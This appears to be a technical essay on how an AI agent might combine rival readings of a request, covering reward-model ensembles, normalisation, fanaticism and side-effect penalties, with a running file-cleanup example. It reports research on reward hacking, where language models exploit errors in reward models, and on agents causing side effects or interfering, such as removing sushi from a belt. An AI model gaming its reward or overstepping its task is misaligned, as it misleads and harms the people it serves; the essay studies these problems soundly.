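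After training, the best new function and the thresholded rule differed very little. During training, the agent with the curved function averaged 6.5 points in a task with breakable bottles, compared with 1.8 for the thresholded agent. In a box-pushing puzzle where one wrong push is irreversible, it averaged −10.3, compared with 10.8. When the researchers multiplied the alignment scores by 10, its average in the puzzle rose to 10.9. When they multiplied them by 100 in the bottle task, its average fell to −3.5. The results therefore depended heavily on the units of the alignment scores. These tests also differ from a choice among rival readings, because both objectives applied at once.

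### Reward models as rival estimates

Experiments on language models come closer to the problem of rival readings. Developers ask people which of two responses they prefer and train a reward model to predict the answers. They then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model, or have it write n responses and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling). Both methods tend to find responses that the reward model overrates. Past some point, higher scores go with worse responses, which is called overoptimisation or reward hacking. Several reward models trained with different random seeds give rival estimates of one intended standard, and a developer can combine their scores with any of the rules above.

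Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the average, the minimum and the variance penalty. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained groups of five smaller ones on its choices. In some runs they mislabelled a quarter of the choices to approximate how often human raters disagree. They used each rule to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, but the average did when the labels were noisy. All three rules beat the typical single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for departing from the original model.

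Coste and colleagues note that the minimum works as long as at least one member of the group doesn't overrate the response, whereas a single faulty member can raise the average. For the same reason, the strong Pareto condition is less attractive for reward models than for readings. If one reward model gives a response a much higher score than the others do, the language model has probably found an error in that one, so a penalty for disagreement is reasonable. But readings of a request are supposed to differ, so if an index is worth 8 under one reading and 2 under the others, the disagreement isn't a sign of a mistake.

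With real human preferences, the cautious rules lost most of their advantage. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, starting from five separate pretraining runs. They were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but gave different scores to the responses that optimisation produced. In best-of-n sampling, the rules generally performed similarly, and averaging the scores was usually best or close to it. Taking the minimum score was worse overall, though it did slightly better than averaging on one summarisation task with the smaller reward models.

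Diversity within the group mattered too. On the summarisation task, with the largest reward models and the average as the rule, groups from different pretraining runs produced summaries that beat the original model's 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for groups that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for single reward models. (A larger reward model did the judging.)

Eisenstein and colleagues also had to set the zero point of each reward model's scores. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only how much better one response to a prompt is than another. Adding 5 to all its scores for that prompt changes none of its predictions, but it can change which reward model gives the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the minimum is meaningless unless the zero points are set in some way, so they added a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards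 zero.

*A Unifying Lens*, a purely theoretical paper from 2026, offers an explanation for the mixed record of the minimum. The average, the minimum and the variance penalty correspond to different assumptions about the adversary and the distribution of scores. The minimum assumes an adversary who can shift credence freely, so it discards every score but the lowest, which is wasteful when the group is small or its members make similar errors. The paper recommends the variance penalty for small groups, because five or ten scores are too few to estimate the terms of the series beyond the variance. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% for a group of five.

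Other work from 2026 is more favourable to the minimum. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, split the preference data into separate parts and trained a language model on each. Their method weights each response to a prompt based on the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it, which favours responses that are reasonably likely under all the models. It can draw a response from one model and accept it more often when the others assign it similar probabilities, so it takes longer when the probabilities differ.

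For problems with finitely many prompts and responses, Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee that requires the data to cover only the policy used for comparison, not every possible policy. Their method improved on standard preference training for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also proves that pessimism helps best-of-n sampling, though in a model that it describes as too simple to represent real language or reward modelling.

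### Errors that every estimate shares

No way of combining the scores helps when all the reward models are wrong in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues found five such errors. An assistant trained for helpfulness began to write lists in about half its answers, although only about 8% of the responses in the preference data contained them. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original text. When the training rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every reward model in the group scored these changes as improvements, so the minimum score rose along with the average.

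Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a related result about averaging reward models. If the reward models' errors are independent and have no overall bias, a language model trained on the average approaches the performance of one trained on the true reward as more reward models are added. If the errors have a shared part, averaging does not remove it, and the language model approaches the performance of one trained on the true reward plus that shared error. They also show that the resulting loss can grow exponentially with the size of the error and grows as developers weaken the penalty for departing from the original model.

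Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much a group of J judges reduces the error. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between judges is ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If five judges' scores each have variance σ² and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average is 0.6σ², about the same as for 1.7 independent judges. In one test with real models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

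Disagreement among the judges can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers were that much better. No calculation on the scores alone can distinguish the two cases, so a developer needs some outside measure of quality. The closest parallel for readings is an intended reading that nobody listed. Agreement among the listed readings doesn't show whether the intended one would agree too.

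Afrin and Shihab also compared the rules directly, using five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems with checkable answers. The minimum and the variance penalty each selected a correct answer 10.8% of the time and the plain average 10.0%, a difference of one problem. Five judges did better than one by an average of 2.8 percentage points. The small model that wrote the answers was right only about 3% of the time, and most problems had no correct answer among the 32, so the test had little power to separate the rules.

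Caution can also interact badly with later training. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a language model on human preferences, with a weak, medium or strong penalty for departing from the original model. This form of pessimism restricts the model's behaviour rather than taking a minimum over estimates. They then trained each copy further on the average score of three reward models, while checking its accuracy on mathematics problems. The damage, measured by how far and for how long the reward score ran ahead of accuracy, was 31.1 after the weak penalty, 43.0 after the medium one and 145.8 after the strong one.

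Sahoo and colleagues suggest that the strong penalty made the model's responses less varied, which left it fewer ways to improve without exploiting errors in the reward models. Their data barely support this. The measured randomness of the model's output was almost the same in all three cases, and their derivation implies that it should rise with the penalty. The damage measure also looks unstable, since the gap between reward and accuracy swung to about minus three million in the run with the weak penalty. The experiment covered only three settings and one family of models, so it is weak evidence that caution caused the damage, though it is a reason to test a cautious model again after further training.

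## How much influence does an extreme or mistaken reading gain?

The shared-drive table puts its three readings (free up space, easy to find, complete record) on a common scale. An error in recording the values for one reading can break that scale without changing how the options rank under that reading. Someone might enter the complete-record values in cents and the others in dollars, which multiplies the complete-record values by 100. Deleting old files (D) is then worth −400 under that reading, sorting into folders (F) 100 and labelling (L) 200. Or someone might add 5 to each of the original complete-record values, perhaps to avoid negative scores, while the assistant still measures gains from zero. Deleting is then worth 1, sorting 6 and labelling 7.

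| Rule | Original values | Complete record × 100 | Complete record + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | D (6.6) | L (22.2) | D (7.1) |
| Maximin | L (2) | F (4) | F (4) |
| Nash product | F (4.10) | F (6.49) | D (6.02) |

Under the expected value rule, multiplying one reading's values by 100 has the same effect as multiplying its credence by 100 relative to the others. Adding 5 to those values instead raises every option's average by 0.5, so the choice stays the same. Under the Nash product, the multiplication doesn't change the choice, because it
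 multiplies every option's product by the same factor, 100^0.1 or about 1.58. But adding 5 turns deletion's loss of 4 into an apparent gain of 1, so the rule no longer excludes deletion. If the assistant had also raised the baseline to 5 under that reading, neither the gains nor the choice would have changed.

Maximin changes its choice in both cases. Its choice is guaranteed to stay the same only when a change applies to every reading at once. Oddly, the multiplication reduces the complete-record reading's influence on the choice between folders and labels. At 100 and 200, its values are no longer the lowest for either option, so the free-up-space reading determines the choice. Under maximin, a reading gains influence over losses when its numbers are large, and over gains when they are small. The addition doesn't affect the result of minimax regret, but the multiplication changes it from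 a tie between deletion and folders to a choice of labels.

*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) summarises a result from social choice theory, the study of how to combine preferences, for engineers who allocate shared resources such as fast lanes on a motorway. If the parties' values have no common scale, the Nash product is the only formula that respects Pareto improvements and compares any two options using only the parties' values for those two. It meets these conditions only if gains are measured from a fixed benchmark. So a designer can do without a common unit, but has to supply a zero point for each reading.

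### Putting readings on one scale

A designer who wants to average the readings can rescale them first. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares several ways to do this for moral theories. Range normalisation, which the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000, gives each theory's worst option a value of 0 and its best option a value of 1. Variance normalisation gives every theory the same variance across the options.

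On the shared drive, the averages after range normalisation are about 0.77 for deletion, 0.62 for folders and 0.33 for labels (ignoring a constant shared by all three). Variance normalisation also puts deletion first. Neither result changes if someone enters the complete-record values in cents by mistake, so normalisation corrects that error. But it would also hide a real difference in seriousness, because the assistant would still delete the files even if losing the record were 100 times as serious as the table shows.

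The designer also has to decide which options to rescale over. The narrow method uses only the options in the current choice, so every choice has the same stakes under every reading. With two options, the agent therefore chooses the one ranked higher by the readings with more total credence. This can produce cycles. Suppose three equally probable readings rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two readings rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A, so the agent would choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

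The broad method, which the paper prefers, rescales over all the choices the agent might face. A reading can then have high stakes in one choice and low stakes in another. But an agent will rarely know how an option compares with everything it might have been offered.

The paper objects to range normalisation with a case about Sophie, who has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% credence in a theory that forbids all lying. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family. Range normalisation gives both theories the same range, so a lie under the second theory is as bad as moving from the top of the utilitarian scale to the bottom. Even at 1% credence, that outweighs saving a few lives, so Sophie tells the truth. She would do the same if her credence in the second theory were 0.000001%.

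The paper's first argument for its own choice, variance, is geometric. It treats the values that a theory gives to n options as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Theories that value all options equally have no effect on the choice, and their points form a line. A theory's straight-line distance from this line is proportional to the standard deviation of its values, so giving theories equal variance puts them equally far from having no effect. Other measures of distance support other methods, including range. The paper therefore adds a second argument, based on how much a theory's expected value rises when the agent gives it slightly more credence, which also supports variance.

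Variance normalisation can give great influence to a reading under which only one outcome has any value. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* gives the example of Bob, who assigns the maximum value, 1, to one option and the minimum, 0, to every other. If there are n options, the standard deviation of Bob's values is √(n − 1)/n, or about 1/√n when n is large. Dividing by it widens the gap between Bob's favourite and the rest from 1 to about √n. With enough options, Bob outvotes billions of people with ordinary preferences.

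The post argues that this problem arises between people but not between moral theories, since someone who is unsure about morality compares only a few actions. Software can compare far more. If the assistant can keep or delete each of 20 old files, it has about a million possible plans. Suppose that under one reading, each deletion is worth 1 point, and under the other, the person wants every file left alone and all changes are equally bad. After variance normalisation, deleting all 20 files beats leaving them by about 8.9 under the first reading, and leaving them beats every other plan by 1,024 under the second. The assistant therefore leaves the files alone once its credence in the second reading passes about 0.9%. With 40 files, a credence of about one in 80,000 is enough. Under range normalisation, the threshold is 50% in both cases.

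Armstrong found further advantages to using the range in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which draws on joint work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Adding an exact copy of an option can change the variance but not the range. The variance can also change when the agent learns a fact irrelevant to every theory, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal, and could base its choice on that fact. Armstrong called the range method the "dumbest" of the five he compared, but it had the best formal properties.

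A commenter suggested giving a dollar the same value under every theory instead, but this goes wrong for theories in which money hardly matters. It seems a better starting point for everyday requests, where the readings concern things one person already trades off against each other, such as storage fees and time spent searching.

### Where to put the zero

The Nash product needs a baseline, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list three natural candidates. The first is to do nothing. The second is the worst point, which combines the lowest available value under each reading, even if no single option has all of those values. The third is the random dictator, which picks each reading with probability equal to its credence and then does whatever is best under the reading picked.

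On the shared drive, with lotteries allowed, the baseline makes a large difference. In every case, the assistant draws between deletion and folders.

| Baseline | Its value under the three readings | Chance of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0, 0, 0 | about 4% |
| Worst point | 0, 0, −4 | about 67% |
| Random dictator | 6.8, 5.2, −1.4 | about 48% |

Under the complete-record reading, deletion is a loss of 4 if the baseline is doing nothing. If the baseline is the worst point, deletion is a gain of zero, so even a small chance of folders counts as an improvement. The random-dictator baseline already includes deleting the files half the time, so under the complete-record reading outcomes can fall only a little below it.

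The worst point can also depend on options that the assistant would never take. Suppose it could also wipe the whole drive, with values of 9, 0 and −50. Deleting only the old files is better under every reading, but the option to wipe the drive lowers the worst point under the complete-record reading to −50. Under that reading, deletion and folders then have gains of 46 and 51, which are so close that the reading barely affects the choice, and the assistant is certain to delete the old files. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest finding the worst point using only options that have no Pareto improvement. The chance of deletion is then about 69%, whether or not the assistant could wipe the drive.

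The random dictator has a different weakness. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a person, Bill, who wants everyone else to suffer. The chance that the draw will select Bill makes the baseline worse for everyone else, so they will concede a good deal to him to avoid the draw. The more harm he wants to do, the more he gets. According to the post, this is unlikely among the theories that one person takes seriously. But readings can differ this sharply without hostility. "Tidy the drive" could mean "wipe it for the next team". If wiping were worth −1,000 under the complete-record reading, a 1% credence in the wiping reading would lower the complete-record baseline by about 10. Even certain deletion would then count as a gain over that baseline.

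Armstrong also proposed the random dictator for averaging, in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019). The method divides each reading's values by the gap between its best policy and the random dictator. It doesn't depend on how anyone labels or counts the options, but he noticed that it counts credence twice. Suppose two readings have credences of 0.9 and 0.1 and rank two options in opposite orders, each giving its better option 1 and the other 0. The random dictator is worth 0.9 under the first reading and 0.1 under the second, so the gaps are 0.1 and 0.9. Dividing by these gaps and then weighting by credence gives the first reading 81 times as much influence as the second, though its credence is only 9 times as high.

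Maximin also needs a zero point for each reading, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested three ways of setting it in an appendix to their work on Alice's robot. They point out that if one of two available actions has a value of zero under every sampled reward function, maximin picks it unless the other action is better under all of them. An arbitrary decision about how to assign numbers to the features can therefore determine what the robot does.

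The first reference point gave the robot's starting position a value of zero, which encourages the robot to stay put when it is very unsure about the rewards. The second gave zero to the average features that the robot encountered in training, so an unsure robot tries to repeat familiar behaviour. The third subtracted a term reflecting the reward available along all possible paths, which favours paths that compare well with the alternatives under every sampled reward function.

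The training average did best in this preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this was because the test maps resembled the training maps apart from the lava, so the robot could usually find a familiar route. They expect the best reference point to depend on the situation. An assistant asked to tidy a drive could similarly measure gains relative to what it normally does with such requests, but that baseline would be a poor choice for a drive unlike any it had tidied before.

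### Small credences and vast stakes

Even with a correct scale and a sensible zero, the expected value rule lets a reading control the choice if the values it assigns are large enough, however small its credence, as long as it is positive. In the original shared-drive example, deletion loses to folders if the harm to the record is above 25. If the credence in a complete record falls from 0.1 to one in a million, and the rest still splits 5 to 4, deletion still loses once the harm exceeds about 2.9 million.

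Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a woman called Heiyau who is almost sure that insects aren't sentient. But there are about 10^19 insects, roughly a billion for every human, and she decides that this more than makes up for her tiny credence that they can suffer. So she gives nearly all her time and money to a project she thinks is almost certainly worthless. Philosophers call this kind of result fanaticism.

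Armstrong gives a more extreme example, a theory he calls exponential utilitarianism, which multiplies average happiness by two to the power of the population. For a population of ten thousand, the multiplier is about 10^3010, so no credence anyone could seriously state would be small enough to cancel it. Even if the theory is silly, a program that generates candidate reward functions could easily produce one with an exponent in the wrong place.

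Maximin can reject an option because of a small loss under a reading with almost no credence. If the baseline is zero and some other option is harmless under every reading, a loss of 0.01 under one reading rules an option out just as a loss of a million would.

Under the Nash product, a reading can't gain influence through larger numbers alone. Its influence depends on how its gains compare with one another, and therefore on the baseline. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out when the less probable side wins outright. Suppose there are two readings and two options, a₁ and a₂, and lotteries between them. Reading 1 has the high credence p₁ and ranks a₁ higher, and reading 2 has the low credence p₂ and ranks a₂ higher. In terms of gains, the rule selects a₂ for certain if

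p₂/p₁ > [(g₁(a₁) − g₁(a₂)) / g₁(a₂)] × [g₂(a₂) / (g₂(a₂) − g₂(a₁))].

The formula is derived by checking whether the product would rise if an agent certain to choose a₂ gave a₁ a small chance instead. The first bracket is the loss from choosing a₂ under reading 1, divided by the gain that remains under that reading. The second is the gain from a₂ under reading 2, divided by the loss from switching to a₁ under that reading. If both are small, reading 2 can determine the choice with very little credence.

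This can happen with ordinary numbers. Suppose the assistant has 99% credence that the goal is to free up space and 1% that it is to keep a complete record, and can choose only deletion or folders. Deletion is worth 10 under the first reading and −4 under the second, and folders are worth 4 and 1. The drive is nearly full and will lock tonight if the assistant does nothing, so doing nothing is worth −1,000 and −4. Relative to that baseline, deletion gains 1,010 and 0, and folders gain 1,004 and 5. The right-hand side is 6/1,004 × 5/5, or about 0.006, and the left-hand side is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.010. The assistant therefore sorts the files into folders because of a reading it gives only 1% credence, although deletion has the higher expected value, 9.86 against 3.97.

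Doing nothing is so bad for storage that both options look like nearly complete successes under the free-up-space reading. The difference between them hardly counts, so that reading has a weak bargaining position. If the assistant instead measured gains from the present state of the drive, the inequality would fail, but the chance of deletion would still be only about 19%. The drive as it is already nearly satisfies the complete-record reading, so most lotteries that include deletion would cause a loss under that reading. If the assistant measured gains from the worst point, the chance of deletion would be 99%.

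### Is fanaticism a mistake?

Few people think an agent should ignore stakes altogether. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think a 40% credence that eating meat is as bad as cannibalism might well be reason enough for someone who only slightly prefers the taste of meat to avoid it. They also think that someone who is nearly certain of consequentialism, the view that only results matter, but has a small remaining credence that killing is forbidden, would arguably be right to refuse to kill one person for a somewhat greater good. It is hard to say where this kind of caution ends and Heiyau's behaviour begins.

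The same dispute arises when the uncertainty is about ordinary facts. In Nick Bostrom's case of Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an astronomically large reward in return for a wallet, and maximizing expected value seems to require handing it over. Some philosophers conclude that expected value is the wrong rule for tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. Others keep the rule but limit how valuable anything can be, or allow a rational person to give outlandish possibilities zero credence. Nick Beckstead argues that any rule that avoids fanaticism must be timid, meaning that it sometimes forbids accepting an arbitrarily small drop in the probability of success in return for an arbitrarily large increase in the payoff.

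*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends "equal say", the principle that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions. It also reports the familiar objection that theories have no claim to fair treatment, so if little is at stake under some theory, the agent should represent it that way. Its authors disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare.

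A better argument than fairness is that someone who is confident in one theory, whichever it is, shouldn't generally end up with actions that are very bad under it. Suppose someone is unsure whether to maximise average or total happiness, and puts the two theories on one scale by making them agree about worlds with a single inhabitant. In a world of billions, the stakes under the total theory are then so much larger that it determines almost every choice, even at a low credence. If the theories are made to agree about worlds of 10^100 people instead, the average theory determines almost every choice, and nothing in either theory determines which scale to use.

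How much influence a large number should have on the reading of a request depends largely on where the number came from. If there is a 1% chance that a hospital's old files include the only record of patients' allergies, the stakes are real, and an assistant would be wrong to discount them just to give each reading equal influence. If the number came from an arbitrary unit or an error in a generated reward function, the assistant has no reason to give it weight. None of the three rules can distinguish these cases, because each takes only the number as input.

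### Cutoffs and caps

The simplest defence is to drop every reading whose credence is below some threshold. The threshold is arbitrary, and the result also depends on how finely the designer divides up the readings. Suppose that under each of 20 readings, a different program depends on the old files. If each reading has a credence of 0.9%, together they make up 18%, but a cutoff at 1% removes them all. Merging them into one reading would keep them above the cutoff, but the designer would need a rule for when to merge.

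Capping values avoids this problem, though small credences can still add up. On a scale from 0 to 1, a reading with credence p can't contribute more than p to the difference between two options' averages. After range normalisation, deletion led folders by 0.15, so a new reading would need a credence of about 13% to reverse that order, however extreme it was.

But a cap on values has much the same effect as a threshold on credence. Suppose the assistant keeps the original scale and counts no loss as larger than 100. The complete-record reading can then change the choice from deletion to folders only if its credence is above about 2.8%. Below that, the assistant chooses deletion whether it would lose one contract or the company's entire archive. A cap of 1,000 lowers the figure to about 0.3%. Someone has to pick the cap, and Sophie's case shows how much can depend on where the ends of the scale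 lie.

The cap seems the better of the two for readings because it doesn't depend on how the designer divides them. A designer who picks a cap can at least work out which credences it rules out in typical cases, and ask whether those should be ignored.

### Trolley problems in a grid world

Ecoffet and Lehman were among the first to build these ideas into learning agents. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), they placed agents in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent acts. The agents split their credence between a utilitarian theory, which counts everyone harmed, and a deontological one, which counts only harm the agent causes.

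They compared three methods. The first was plain averaging. The second, variance voting, scores each action a in situation s by

Σ Cᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ.

Here Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, and Qᵢ is the expected total future value, by that theory's standards, if the agent takes this action and then follows its compromise policy. μᵢ is the average of Qᵢ over the available actions. σᵢ is a standard deviation based on all the situations the agent meets, so this is a broad normalisation. In the third method, Nash voting, each theory has a limited voting budget for an episode and learns to use it to its own advantage. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy, and it doesn't maximise the Nash product.

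As expected, the result of averaging depended on the units each theory used. Flipping a switch would divert the trolley from X people onto one person, which the deontological theory scored at −1. With equal credences, the average favours flipping the switch when X is above 2. Changing the score to −10 represents the same preferences but raises the threshold to 11. Variance voting gave the same results with either score.

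Nash voting did worse in other ways. When an episode contained a single decision, the theory with more credence won regardless of how many people were on the track, because there was no later decision to save votes for. With two decisions in an episode, the stakes made some difference. Another version added a middle option, which harmed two people but avoided pushing a man onto the track. Nash voting almost never chose this option, while variance voting chose it when the credences were fairly close.

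Ecoffet and Lehman then added a "doomsday" action that both theories ranked last, at −300 for the utilitarian theory and −10 for the deontological one. No agent chose it and Nash voting was unaffected, but in many situations variance voting switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. A single choice with five people on the track shows why. The utilitarian theory prefers diverting the trolley by 4 points, only about 0.03 of its standard deviation with doomsday included, while the deontological theory opposes it by 1 point, about 0.22 of its own standard deviation.

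In one grid world, a utilitarian and a deontological theory shared control of an agent, which had to lie to a guard before it could push the man. When each theory's values were trained as if that theory would control every later step, the agent often told the lie and then didn't push. That outcome is worse under the deontological theory than doing nothing, and no better under the utilitarian one. Calculating the values from what the agent would actually do next almost eliminated the problem. An assistant that scores the first step of a plan under each reading separately could make the same mistake, for instance by moving files out of their folders for a reorganisation that it then abandons.

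These experiments used tiny worlds, fixed credences and hand-written theories, and they didn't test maximin or the Nash product. They mostly confirm that working agents behave as the formulas imply.

Ecoffet and Lehman also argue against choosing at random, which is relevant to the lotteries that the Nash product recommends. Suppose a theory with 0.1% credence favours shutting down the internet forever, and at every step the agent acts on a theory drawn at random according to its credences. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of drawing that theory at least once is about 63%. Drawing only once, before the agent starts work, would reduce the danger. But they doubt this would help much in practice, because many teams would deploy agents with different credences, and every revision of the credences would require another draw.

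## How do penalties on side effects relate to these rules?

The rules so far require a list of readings and a value for every option under each. Many designers instead keep the one goal they wrote down and subtract an impact penalty, which grows the more the agent changes the world beyond what the task requires. An assistant told to free up space would earn points for each gigabyte and lose some for each file it moved or deleted. Some of these penalties are maximin in another form, while others are closer to averaging.

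### A ball of readings

Suppose every reading scores an option by a weighted sum of its effects on features such as gigabytes freed and files lost. Let w₀ be the weights the designer wrote down, and let d be the differences between the option's effects and the baseline's. Under the stated goal, the option's gain is w₀·d, the sum of each weight times the matching difference.

Now suppose the designer trusts these weights only roughly, and counts any list w within a distance ε of w₀ as a possible reading. If w = w₀ + u, where u has length at most ε, the gain is

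w·d = w₀·d + u·d.

The last term is lowest when u has length ε and points in the opposite direction to d. It then equals −ε‖d‖, where ‖d‖ is the length of d. So

min over w of w·d = w₀·d − ε‖d‖.

Because the possible readings form a ball around w₀, an agent that applies maximin to their gains makes the same choices as one that pursues only w₀, with a penalty proportional to how far its behaviour departs from the baseline. The strength of the penalty, ε, is the largest error the designer wants to guard against.

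For example, suppose the stated goal gives 1 point per gigabyte freed and ignores lost files. Deleting old files frees 8 gigabytes and loses 600 files. Clearing temporary files frees 5 gigabytes and loses nothing. If we count lost files in hundreds, the lengths of d are √(8² + 6²) = 10 and 5. At ε = 0.5, deletion scores 8 − 5 = 3 and clearing scores 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, so the assistant deletes the old files. At ε = 0.7, the scores are 1 and 1.5, so it clears the temporary files instead. The worst reading for deletion at ε = 0.7 gives 0.44 points per gigabyte freed and subtracts 0.42 points per hundred files lost, though the designer never mentioned lost files.

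Once ε reaches 1, the length of w₀, the ball includes a reading that gives every feature a weight of zero, so no option can beat doing nothing. Jessica Taylor's status-quo rule has the same problem when its set of readings is too broad. The units also matter, because if the designer counted lost files individually and kept ε the same, the length of d for deletion would be about 600.

The shape of the set of possible weights determines the form of the penalty. If each weight can be wrong by up to ε independently of the others, the set is a box, and the penalty is ε times the sum of the absolute differences.

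### Penalties that designers already use

Many reinforcement learning methods give an agent a bonus for entropy (randomness in its actions), mainly so that it explores. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, show that such a bonus also protects against errors in the reward. Their result covers any convex penalty on behaviour, including the entropy bonus. The policy that does best after the penalty is also optimal for a worst-case reward. An imaginary adversary chooses this reward and is penalised for moving away from the stated one, by an amount that depends on the form of the penalty on behaviour.

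Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out which rewards the adversary can choose. One of their cases is the Kullback–Leibler penalty, which developers also use to keep a language model close to its original version. For a single decision, let π(a) be the probability that the agent takes action a and π₀(a) the probability under a reference policy. The agent maximises

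Σ π(a) r(a) − k Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

For any π, this score equals the lowest average reward over all functions r′ that satisfy

Σ π₀(a) exp((r(a) − r′(a))/k) ≤ 1.

The minimum is at r′(a) = r(a) − k log(π(a)/π₀(a)). The adversary lowers the reward for actions the agent takes more often than the reference policy does, and raises it for actions the agent takes less often. Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy takes each with probability 0.5, and k = 1. The agent's best policy takes the first action with probability 0.73. The worst-case reward is then about 0.62 for either action, so the agent would gain nothing by shifting probability from one to the other. A larger k lets the adversary choose from more rewards and keeps the agent closer to the reference policy.

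If the intended reward is in this set, the agent earns at least its penalised score. How useful that guarantee is depends on the reference policy. Apart from a constant, the entropy bonus is a Kullback–Leibler penalty whose reference policy picks actions uniformly at random. An assistant acting at random on a shared drive would delete a lot of files, so staying close to that behaviour gives little protection.

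### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Some earlier work on side effects started from a different question, which was how an agent's actions change its ability to pursue goals other than the stated one. In 2020, Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies n auxiliary reward functions, which need not resemble what anyone wants. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect under function i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that function. Leaving out a scaling factor, the agent's reward for each action is

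r(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing for that step and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the only auxiliary function rewards putting flowers in a vase, and a robot could earn 5 under it. If a shortcut would break the vase, that 5 falls to zero. With λ = 1, the robot takes the shortcut only if it saves more than 5 points on the stated task.

The shared drive example shows a weakness in this formula. Suppose freeing up space is the stated goal, the other two readings are the auxiliary goals, and the gains from the original example are changes in what the assistant could achieve. The table includes the option of both labelling the files and building a search index (L+).

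| Option | Stated reward | Changes under the other two readings | Average size of change | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: delete old files | 10 | 5, −4 | 4.5 | 2 |
| F: folders, delete duplicates | 4 | 6, 1 | 3.5 | 0 |
| L: labels | 2 | 3, 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| L+: labels and index | 2 | 8, 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the penalty on all changes, the assistant deletes the old files when λ is below about 2.2 and does nothing when λ is higher. It never sorts the files into folders, because the penalty counts making them easier to find as a change, just as it counts damaging the record. Labels score 2 − 2.5λ and labels with the index score 2 − 5λ, so for any positive λ, adding the index lowers the score even though it is a Pareto improvement.

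A penalty on losses alone replaces each absolute change with max(0, −change). Deletion then scores 10 − 2λ and folders score 4, so the assistant switches to folders when λ passes 3 and never chooses to do nothing. Labels score 2 with or without the index. A Pareto improvement never increases a loss, so this penalty never counts against one. But the penalty doesn't reward gains under the auxiliary goals either, so the assistant has no reason to build the index, just as under maximin.

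The two penalties differ because they correspond to maximin over different sets of readings. For a single choice, the penalty on all changes gives the same score as maximin over readings that add to the stated reward some multiple of each auxiliary change, with each multiple between −λ/n and λ/n. Some of these readings give a lower score when files become easier to find. The penalty on losses allows only multiples from 0 to λ/n, which excludes readings that lower the score for improvements.

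A designer may still want to penalise some gains. An agent that suddenly becomes much better at every auxiliary goal may be acquiring power that nobody meant it to have, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that.

Attainable utility preservation combines its auxiliary goals much as the expected value rule would. It averages over them with equal weights, and no single goal can veto an option, so enough stated reward can outweigh any loss. In the table, a λ of 2 still lets the assistant damage the record. A penalty on losses comes close to a veto only when λ is very large, and then it works much like the Nash product's ban on options that leave a reading below the baseline.

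### Future tasks

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue that side effects matter because someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. Their agent earns a bonus for being able to complete future tasks. Each possible task is to reach one particular state, and the bonus is an average over these tasks, which are all equally probable. A task that would take n steps contributes γⁿ to the average, where γ is a little below 1.

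On its own, this bonus gives the agent a reason to interfere. In one of their test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer who will eat it. The agent takes the sushi off the belt because some future tasks involve it. An assistant with the same bonus might stop a colleague from emptying a folder the colleague no longer needs.

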